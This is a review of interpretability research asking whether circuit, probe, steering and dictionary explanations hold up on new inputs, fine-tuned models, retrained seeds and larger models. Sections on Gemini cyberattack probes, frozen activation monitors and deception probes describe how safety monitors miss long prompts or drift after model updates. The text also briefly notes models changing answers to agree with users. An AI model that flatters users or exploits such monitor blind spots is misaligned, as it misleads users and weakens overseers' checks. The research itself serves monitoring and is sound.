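The descriptions of random networks are true, since many entries do respond to one word or a few. This happens because a random network still passes on differences between words. But a good score is not evidence that an entry reflects something the network learned. Heap and colleagues found one difference that the scores missed. Entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models, but stayed tied to particular tokens in random ones. The scores did separate trained from random networks better in small models, and earlier work on chess-playing networks had found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

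A comparison with an untrained network revealed the overlap. Scoring more entries on more text would not have removed it. Behavioral evidence has the advantage here, because a random language model produces gibberish and anyone who reads its outputs can tell that it has learned nothing.

### Three accounts of the same networks

An explanation can also be partly right but get an important step wrong. Since 2023, researchers have given three accounts of how small networks learn to compose the members of a group, which is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. One example is the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and must name the single rearrangement c that is equivalent to a followed by b. There are only 14,400 pairs, so researchers can test the network on all of them.

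*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) based its account on representation theory, which writes each operation as a matrix so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. It proposed that the network converts a and b to matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by comparing its matrix with the product. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the simplest version for cards, the trace counts how many cards c sends to the same place as a followed by b. The right answer scores 5, and no other scores more than 3. The scores in trained networks closely followed the predicted pattern, and Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to use the same method for other groups.

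In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined the neurons of similar networks and proposed a different algorithm. The neurons responded to cosets, which are certain equal-sized subsets of a group. For example, all the rearrangements that send card 1 to position 2 form one coset. A network could use cosets to work out where each card ends up, and give a point to every c that sends that card there. Over five cards, the right answer again gets 5 points.

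In this simplified version, the two algorithms give every candidate the same score for every pair, because both count the cards that end up in the right place. The match between predicted and actual scores, which had seemed to support matrix multiplication, supports cosets equally well. The two accounts differ in the intermediate steps, and Stander and colleagues did not find the matrix multiplication there.

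*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gave a third account, which explains why both earlier ones looked right. Groups of neurons use a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. The operations that send a given vector to the same vector form a coset, so a researcher can find both matrices and cosets in the same neurons.

The third account's proponents also tested it more strictly, by using it to prove a minimum accuracy from the weights without running every pair. An account that omits an important part of the computation gives a weak guarantee or none. For the group of rearrangements of five cards, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, but they could get no useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. The third account may also be incomplete for the other 55%.

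Testing more inputs could not have settled the matter, because researchers could already run them all. Someone who generalizes only from outputs could not have made this mistake about these networks, since a complete record of outputs leaves no unseen cases to predict. The wrong explanation would not have caused errors in predicting an unchanged network's answers, but it could mislead researchers about what happens when they alter a neuron, or about which parts of the method a network trained on another group will share.

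## New inputs to an unchanged network

A description of a network can fail on new inputs even when the weights stay fixed, because it leaves out parts that made no difference on the old inputs. Some of those parts were inactive, and others were redundant because another part supplied the same information.

Suppose an attention head chooses between two brackets by adding a large score and a small score for each. On familiar strings, the large scores differ by at least 10 and the small ones by at most 1, so a description that ignores the small scores predicts every choice correctly. On a new string where the large scores tie, the small scores determine the choice, so the description can't predict it.

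### Simplified versions of a bracket network

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of failure by simplifying part of a network and comparing the result with the original on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The networks had to predict the correct closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier.

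The networks learned something close to an algorithm that people had already written for this task. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the head in the second layer attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The head compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key), and attends most to the position whose key best matches the query.

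Friedman and colleagues recorded keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, found the directions along which they varied most, and discarded the rest. With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Replacing each key and query with the center of its cluster also led to disagreement on new patterns.

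They suggest that the simplified versions keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which would distinguish depth 1 from depth 2 but not from depth 3. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time, but a simplified version with eight directions did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original could handle.

Another simplification, called one-hot attention, used no data and gave all of the head's attention to the best match. It reproduced the original's predictions on every test except greater depth, where it did slightly better. At those depths, the original sometimes attended most to the right bracket but gave other brackets enough attention to make its answer wrong. The one-hot version therefore overestimated the network, unlike the four-direction version, which underestimated it.

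Nobody in this study made a prediction from outputs alone. The simplest one, that perfect scores on familiar strings would continue, would have been right about new patterns and wrong about greater depth. On new patterns, it would have done better than the four-direction version.

The effect also appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words already used in the function. When they simplified one head, which seems to be an induction head, the prediction for repeated words stayed the same in 75% of cases in Java but in as few as 61% in an unseen language.

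Collecting keys and queries from a wider range of strings might fix some of this. But the method would still discard any direction that accounts for little of the variation, even one that matters for new cases. The networks were small. The failures concern the simplified keys, queries and attention, and the verbal account, that the head attends to the most recent unmatched bracket, held up better.

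### Feature dictionaries on unfamiliar text

*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Activations on one kind of text lie mostly along a limited set of directions, which a dictionary trained on that text learns to cover. On other text, the main directions change. If a dictionary covers a single direction and the activations turn away from it by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a fraction sin²θ of their squared length, which is a quarter at 30° and half at 45°. Lim and colleagues prove bounds for the general case, where the extra loss grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of directions.

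Faithfulness was measured by removing the 32 most important features and recording how far the score of the model's prediction fell. On prompts designed to induce false answers, a transcoder for GPT-2 small scored 0.74. After its dictionary was realigned using about 2,000 activations from the new prompts, it scored 0.96. Realignment requires running the model on the new kind of prompt first, so the improvement is a repair rather than a forecast.

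The rotation of the directions also can't be the whole explanation. When Lim and colleagues only rotated the dictionary, it lined up perfectly with the new directions, but the score fell to 0.44. The score improved only when they also refitted the individual features. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a public dictionary of 128,000 features, the full repair raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794. New text may degrade large dictionaries less, or this repair may help them less.

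Researchers can also pick a feature that does not carry over when the dictionary contains one that does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched dictionaries of Google's Gemma 2 model for features that indicate whether the model can answer a question. On the reading-comprehension questions used for the search, the best features were right about 80% of the time, and ordinary probes about 90%. Both transferred unevenly, with the features doing badly on yes/no questions and the probe on questions about celebrities' ages. One of the dictionaries contained good features for both kinds of question, but the researchers had not selected them.

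### Changing the answer labels in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest early test of a circuit explanation on altered prompts. It examines how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, outputs the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Out of about 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect favoring the right letter. Patching all 45 from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance.

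Some of them were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues could reduce these heads' keys and queries to three dimensions without loss. They guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so that a query for "second item" matches the key of whatever label comes second. If so, the heads should work the same way with any set of labels.

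| Change to the prompt | Result with three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons in place of new lines | No significant difference |
| Introductory sentence removed | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters in place of A to D | Recovers a third to a half of the loss |
| 1 to 4 in place of A to D | Heads seem to contribute nothing |

With random letters as labels, the keys and queries pointed in roughly the same directions but were shorter. The heads therefore seem to use a general signal for an item's place in a list, plus something specific to A, B, C and D. The result for numbers is harder to interpret because Chinchilla did badly on those questions. Lieberum and colleagues expected the details to matter for odd lists, such as one labeled 1, 2, C and D, and their short description of the heads would not have been enough to predict what happens on such lists.

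### Probes for truth and deception

A probe reduces the network much further, often to a single direction in its activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes had an AUC-ROC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. But they scored only about 0.55, close to chance, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

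They did equally badly when a user asked the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues count a true statement in this setting as a lie because it goes against what the user expects. That label is debatable, so the result about agreeing with users is better evidence of a failure.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so a general direction exists, although training on one kind of statement does not find it. But even a direction that generalizes as a sign of truth may not be part of how the model produces its answers. Steering the model along directions specific to one kind of statement raised its confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse.

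Ying and colleagues explained almost all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing a probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the new dataset. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes transfer only between tasks whose directions are aligned, and that the directions for most pairs of tasks are not. Comparing directions explains past failures better than it predicts new ones, because finding the second direction requires labeled examples from the new dataset, which a researcher could use to test the probe directly.

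A probe that is almost perfect on familiar inputs can give reversed results on new ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 onward. On statements containing "not", the same probes had an AUC-ROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A direction that tracked whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, but ignored the "not", would produce this result. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well, but scores on simple facts did not distinguish them from the probes that failed.

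Five deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) had AUC-ROC scores between 0.57 and 0.72 on examples from outside their training distribution. At a 1% false alarm rate, they detected only about 2% to 8% of the deceptive cases. In November 2026, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* still described moving truthfulness probes between datasets as challenging.

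### Short and long prompts in Gemini

Google DeepMind ran into the problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). It trained most of the probes only on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on requests placed before, after or within very long stretches of code.

| How the probe combines its scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
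|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens (one version) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a malicious request scores +50, and each of 900,000 tokens of ordinary code scores −1. The request alone averages +50, but the whole prompt averages about −0.99, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. Taking the highest single score avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores highly. Averaging within short windows and taking the highest average avoids most errors of both kinds.

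So the activations still contained the information, and the rule for combining the scores caused the failure. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The window rule worked on long prompts without that training, which is some evidence that understanding a failure helps with inputs outside the training set. However, Kramár and colleagues designed the rule after seeing older probes fail on long prompts, so they did not predict the failure.

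### A direction that reverses during a conversation

New inputs can also arise within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to identify the factual answer to yes/no questions. They measured the probe's margin, which is its score for the factual answer minus its score for the false one. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answer higher.

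The margin turned negative soon after a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give opposite answers. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data so that the probe would stay correct in both settings. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

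Checking the probe partway through with basic science questions would have suggested that it was working, even though it was misclassifying the answers that mattered. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about their own consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the side being argued. It changed much less after science-fiction stories. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so tests on small models could miss it.

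Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. If so, the probe may have learned to detect answers that suit the role, which are usually the true ones in an ordinary chat. They tested only a few conversations. The chakra conversation is clearer evidence than the one about consciousness, because whether a model is conscious is disputed. They also measured activations after the model had been given an answer, so they had no simple way to check whether the direction affects what the model would have said. In a separate experiment, steering the model along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

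### Steering directions

Steering can be unreliable even without a long conversation. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each dataset contained questions with one answer that showed some trait and one that did not. They averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers,

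v = mean[a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

and added multiples of v to the activations while the model answered new questions. Their measure of success was how steeply the model's preference for y₊ rose as the multiple increased.

Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Directions that worked well on the original prompts tended to work well on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the average effect was weaker. These figures describe whole datasets, however, and on several datasets steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the inputs, even with the original prompts. This was partly because the effect of steering depended on whether y₊ was labeled A or B, although they had balanced the labels when they computed v.

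Steering transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behavior and the success of transfer. Behavioral evidence therefore weakly predicted when steering would fail. Internal evidence can also help predict this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is more reliable when the individual differences averaged into v point in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer are clearly separated. Researchers can check both conditions before steering the model.

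### What the surviving descriptions had in common

Several descriptions still held after changes to the input that the mechanism should not depend on. The account of Chinchilla's heads held when the punctuation changed. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaced the places and objects in the Mary and John task with unfamiliar ones, and the measured effect of the most important head changed only from 1.02 to 1.07. Rai and colleagues found that circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions in all nine pairs of variants they tried.

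Descriptions failed more often when the new inputs changed something the mechanism computes with, such as the depth of a bracket or the labels in a list. They can fail gradually. In the task of tracking which object is in which box, Rai and colleagues' circuits for neighboring positions had overlap scores of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions, and circuits transferred less well between positions that were farther apart.

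Knowing what information a mechanism uses therefore helps a researcher guess which changes are safe, more than a record of outputs does. The guess can still be wrong, since few people would have expected a probe for facts to depend on the role the model was playing. Fitting a description to more varied data also helped, as with the truth probe trained on every dataset, but this helps predictions from outputs in the same way, so it gives mechanistic explanations no advantage. It also doesn't always work. Lampinen and colleagues' probe, whose training data included opposite-day prompts, still reversed when the conversation turned to chakras.

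## Fine-tuned, retrained and larger networks

The tests on new inputs all used the same weights that researchers had examined. But developers also change the weights by training a model further, training a new one from scratch or building a larger one.

### Training one model further

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, for instance to improve its mathematics or make it refuse dangerous requests. It usually changes the weights only a little, so the model's existing mechanisms have a good chance of surviving.

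*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) gives the best evidence that mechanistic explanations extrapolate better than behavioral evidence. It examines how a language model tracks which object is in which box, a skill that improved after fine-tuning on mathematics. Mostly the same circuit performed the task before and after fine-tuning, by tracking the position of the correct object. When the researchers ran the circuit from the original model with the fine-tuned weights, it performed better than the whole original model. The fine-tuned model improved mainly because it handled the position information better.

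A mechanism can also survive when the outputs suggest that it has gone. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin transformation on top, called a wrapper, which makes a capability look changed. When they fine-tuned the model again on a task where the old capability was useful, the model began using it within a few training steps. Developers could therefore remove a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for an apparently unrelated purpose. Someone with only the model's outputs could discover the surviving capability by running the extra training, but might see no reason to try.

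The strongest contrary evidence comes from tasks that the model could not do before fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies chose tasks that models already did well, so training was unlikely to build anything new. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights on arithmetic, number sequences and similar problems, and searched for a circuit at several checkpoints. The connections in the circuit changed two to three times as fast as the components. New components appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers hardly changed.

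Connections can change without the algorithm changing, and this study compared lists of parts without working out what each part did. The search also kept only the highest-scoring 5% of connections, so a small change in the weights could move a connection across the cutoff. Still, a researcher who used the old wiring diagram to predict the new one would have gotten much of it wrong.

The two sets of results are compatible if fine-tuning reuses a mechanism when the model already has one and builds new connections when it doesn't. In that case, the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, which is behavioral evidence, is a useful clue to whether an old circuit will survive.

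*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) uses the weights of Mistral-7B before fine-tuning to forecast which parts will matter afterward. On four standard tasks, including the one with Mary and John, these forecasts came closer to the fine-tuned model's real circuits than those from methods that relied on the model as it stood. So even for familiar tasks, there are better forecasts than assuming that the old circuit will persist.

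### Old probes on updated models

Developers who use probes to monitor a model often train them once and leave them in place while the model changes. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this practice on two models, one with about two billion weights and the other with about seven billion. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that the model should refuse. Duan froze the probes, updated the models and measured their AUC-ROC again on the same prompts, for 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update.

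Some of the updates only quantized the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Update | Median change in AUC-ROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (several methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
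| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning on top of quantization | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage depended on the probe. Probes for private information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of cases, and probes for requests the model should refuse did so in 8%. The refusal probes stayed fairly accurate even after training aimed at refusals, but training aimed at private information did the most damage to the privacy probes. So a developer can't tell from the purpose of the fine-tuning whether the matching probe will stay accurate.

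New probes trained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. The information was still there, but along a different direction. In a smaller follow-up test, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without labeled examples, which repaired all 111 damaged cases. From facts available before the update, Duan could also predict which probes would degrade most, and these predictions were better than past averages in three of four tests.

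*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found similar losses, of roughly 0.08 to 0.10, after fine-tuning a three-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests. Describing each activation by its similarity to the activations from a set of reference prompts reduced the probes' losses. One version of this method helped in the three-billion-weight model but increased the losses in a seven-billion-weight model.

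A probe can also become less reliable as a monitor after fine-tuning even if its AUC-ROC doesn't change. A monitor raises an alarm when a probe's score passes a fixed threshold. If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of prompts stays the same, but the shift causes more false alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that safety training shifted the rates of detection and false alarms more than the same amount of general training did. This suggests that developers have more reason to recheck their monitors after safety training than after general training.

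Fine-tuning barely changes some probe directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to adopt a different persona. New truth probes trained on these versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe, or an angle of roughly 14 degrees. All the probes were about 96% accurate on the kind of statements used to train them.

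Behavioral evidence goes out of date too. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training, so a model that refused harmful requests before an update may not refuse them afterward. But a filter that reads only the prompt and the reply doesn't depend on where the model stores information, and Duan acknowledges that such filters are easier to reuse across models. This is an advantage over probes for monitoring a model that changes often, although a text filter cannot detect what the model represents internally but never writes down.

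### Clocks and pizzas

A network trained from a new random start inherits no weights from the old one, and a network with a different architecture may not have matching parts. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied both changes in small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. A clock face does the same arithmetic with 12 in place of 59, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

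They described two algorithms for the task. Both begin by placing each number n on a circle, at an angle of 30n degrees in the 12-number version. The number 8 is then at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).

The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. Since the network has coordinates and not angles, it has to multiply them:

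x = cos 240° cos 180° − sin 240° sin 180° = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

y = sin 240° cos 180° + cos 240° sin 180° = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, so the answer is 2. Attention can supply the multiplication.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead, which gives (−0.75, −0.43). This average is at 210°, halfway between the two numbers. Every pair that sums to 2 has its average on the same line through the center, at either 30° or 210°. For example, 1 and 1 average to a point at 30°. Doubling either angle gives the direction of 60°, so the network only has to double the angle of the average. It can do this approximately with absolute values:

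x′ = |−0.75| − |−0.43| = 0.32

y′ = (|−0.75 − 0.43| − |−0.75 + 0.43|)/√2 = 0.61

The resulting point is at about 63°, and the nearest number is again 2. Trained networks use a more complicated version of this step. The name comes from the lines through the center, which divide the disc into slices.

If θ is a number's angle, the two algorithms score each candidate answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

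Pizza: |cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the average's distance from the center, which shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. All the sums below have the answer 2, and the last two columns give the score for that answer.

| Sum | Angle between the numbers | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
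| 9 + 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so the average of their positions is the center, which is not in any slice. Trained networks compensate for this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network got all sums right with its full set of circles, but only 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with one.

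Clock and pizza networks both answer every sum correctly, but they differ in how the right answer's score varies. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this score varies among pairs of numbers with the same gap between them, as a fraction of how much it varies overall. Pizza networks give such pairs similar scores, and the fraction was 0.17 for their example pizza network, compared with 0.85 for their clock network. A second measure compares how the scores respond to small changes in each number's internal representation. A network that averages the two numbers responds to both changes in the same way, while one that multiplies them generally does not. The pizza network scored 99% on this measure and the clock network 33%.

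A tester could compute the first of these measures from outputs alone by recording every candidate's score, not just the winner's. As with the two bracket rules, though, the tester would need to know both algorithms to interpret the pattern.

Small transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Between these extremes, the algorithm depended on how much the network could use attention, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched to the clock. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers on clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. An explanation of one circular network would therefore have poorly predicted how most of the others worked.

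### One algorithm after all?

Researchers at McGill University and elsewhere dispute this contrast in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They trained 703 networks of each of four kinds, including both of Zhong's kinds. In the first layer after attention, the supposed clock and pizza networks both formed the disc of averaged points. So did two networks that Zhong's team had published, one of each type. The researchers conclude that the clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

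Their evidence for a shared representation is strong, but their measurements still show a difference between clock and pizza networks. They measured the statistical distance between pairs of architectures. For the inputs that activate each neuron most, the distance between clock and pizza networks was 0.03, and the largest distance for any pair was 0.29. For Zhong's second measure, the distance between clock and pizza networks was 0.78, and the largest was 1.35. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses Zhong's first measure to classify networks. Every network trained for the paper falls on the clock side, with values from 0.976 to 0.990.

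*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) gives a more general account that covers both. The method resembles identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and by 4. The networks use a looser version, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates that are neighbors on that circle. Since each circle orders the numbers differently, only the right answer is in every group.

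This account predicts that the number of circles grows with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on tasks of many sizes and found that it did. Neither the clock nor the pizza formula would have yielded this successful prediction about new networks. However, the general account doesn't predict what will happen when a researcher changes a particular neuron. Researchers similarly reconciled differing accounts of the networks that compose rearrangements of cards.

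### Language models from different seeds

Results are much less consistent in language models. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten training runs of a 160-million-weight model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The runs differed only in their random seed. All ten models were 91% to 99% accurate on the task with Mary and John, but the number of attention heads needed to carry the answer on at least 90% of prompts varied.

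| Heads needed | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

In one run, a single head was enough on 99.4% of prompts, while in another the best head was enough on only 23.6%. Someone who had studied one run could safely have predicted the accuracy of the other nine, but not how many heads they would use. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that a circuit found in one model trained on medical data should not be treated as an explanation of the disease until it also appears in models trained from other seeds.

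The weights a network inherits strongly affect which circuits it has after further training. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), researchers trained the same model body three times, changing the order of the data, the tokenizer and the initial token representations. When the body started with random weights, the three trained models shared no induction heads. When it started with weights already trained on English, their sets of induction heads had overlap scores of 0.83 to 0.87. This helps explain why circuits survive fine-tuning better than retraining from scratch.

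Other regularities do persist when the random seed changes. Trott's previous-token heads formed at about the same stage of training in each run, though in different places. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in small models trained from four seeds.

Outputs also vary between seeds in ways that accuracy doesn't show. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to the next token. The models became more alike early in training, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again, though this last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. Models agreed more on common words and function words than on rare words and content words. A behavioral claim is therefore most likely to hold after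 retraining when it concerns something common, much as the bracket networks agreed on familiar strings but not on the withheld ones.

### Induction heads in small and large models

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Okafor" appears in an article and "Ada" appears again later, the head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. First, a previous-token head records, at the position of "Okafor", that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head uses that record to attend to "Okafor" and copy it.

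To find induction heads, researchers give the model 50 random tokens and then repeat them. For each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly each head attends to what followed that token in the first copy. The model cannot have memorized random sequences, so strong attention there shows that the mechanism works on text very unlike its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that these heads can in some sense work out of distribution, as long as the earlier part of a text is representative of the later part. It also argues that they play a major role in how large models learn from their prompts.

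Larger models still have induction heads, but the claim about the heads' role holds less well in them. Yin and Steinhardt found similar induction scores in models from 70 million to 7 billion weights. However, the ablations described earlier showed that when models with more than a billion weights learn a task from examples, they hardly depend on heads that do only induction.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as learning from a prompt. The 2022 study measured it by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on that measure in models above 345 million weights, though the difference narrowed as models grew. On tasks taught with ten examples, function-vector heads mattered more. A researcher would have needed to specify the behavior as well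 as the mechanism before extrapolating to a larger model.

A head's function can also change during training. Induction heads appeared in the Pythia models after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had begun as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no function-vector heads become induction heads.

### Following circuits through the Pythia models

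The most encouraging study of network size is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens. The four tasks were completing the Mary and John sentences, choosing a pronoun, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year.

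Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the head that did most to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function just as another gained it. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so these changes would not have been visible in its scores.

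Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the algorithm for the task with Mary and John had changed too. They identified the algorithm in the 160-million-weight model at the end of training. At earlier checkpoints and in larger models, they measured how much of the influence on each step came from the kinds of head used in that algorithm. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. It stayed fairly steady after the circuit formed and did not shift suddenly when individual heads swapped roles.

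This is good evidence that the algorithm persists in outline, though the measure allows up to half of the influence on some steps to come from elsewhere. Some details differed between models. The smallest model to learn the task had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. Heads that lower the scores of names already in the text work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but they help in Pythia because they mostly lower the score of the repeated name.

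Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms. All their models also came from one family and had the same training data, which should make it easier for mechanisms to carry over from one to another.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to eliminate 80% of performance on each task.

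| Model | Mary and John | Repeated random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model family made more difference than size, so a circuit from one family may be a poor guide to a model of the same size from another. Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to the shared keys and values, but the families also differ in training data and methods. The counts are not quite comparable either, because disabling one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 can disable six or seven heads at once.

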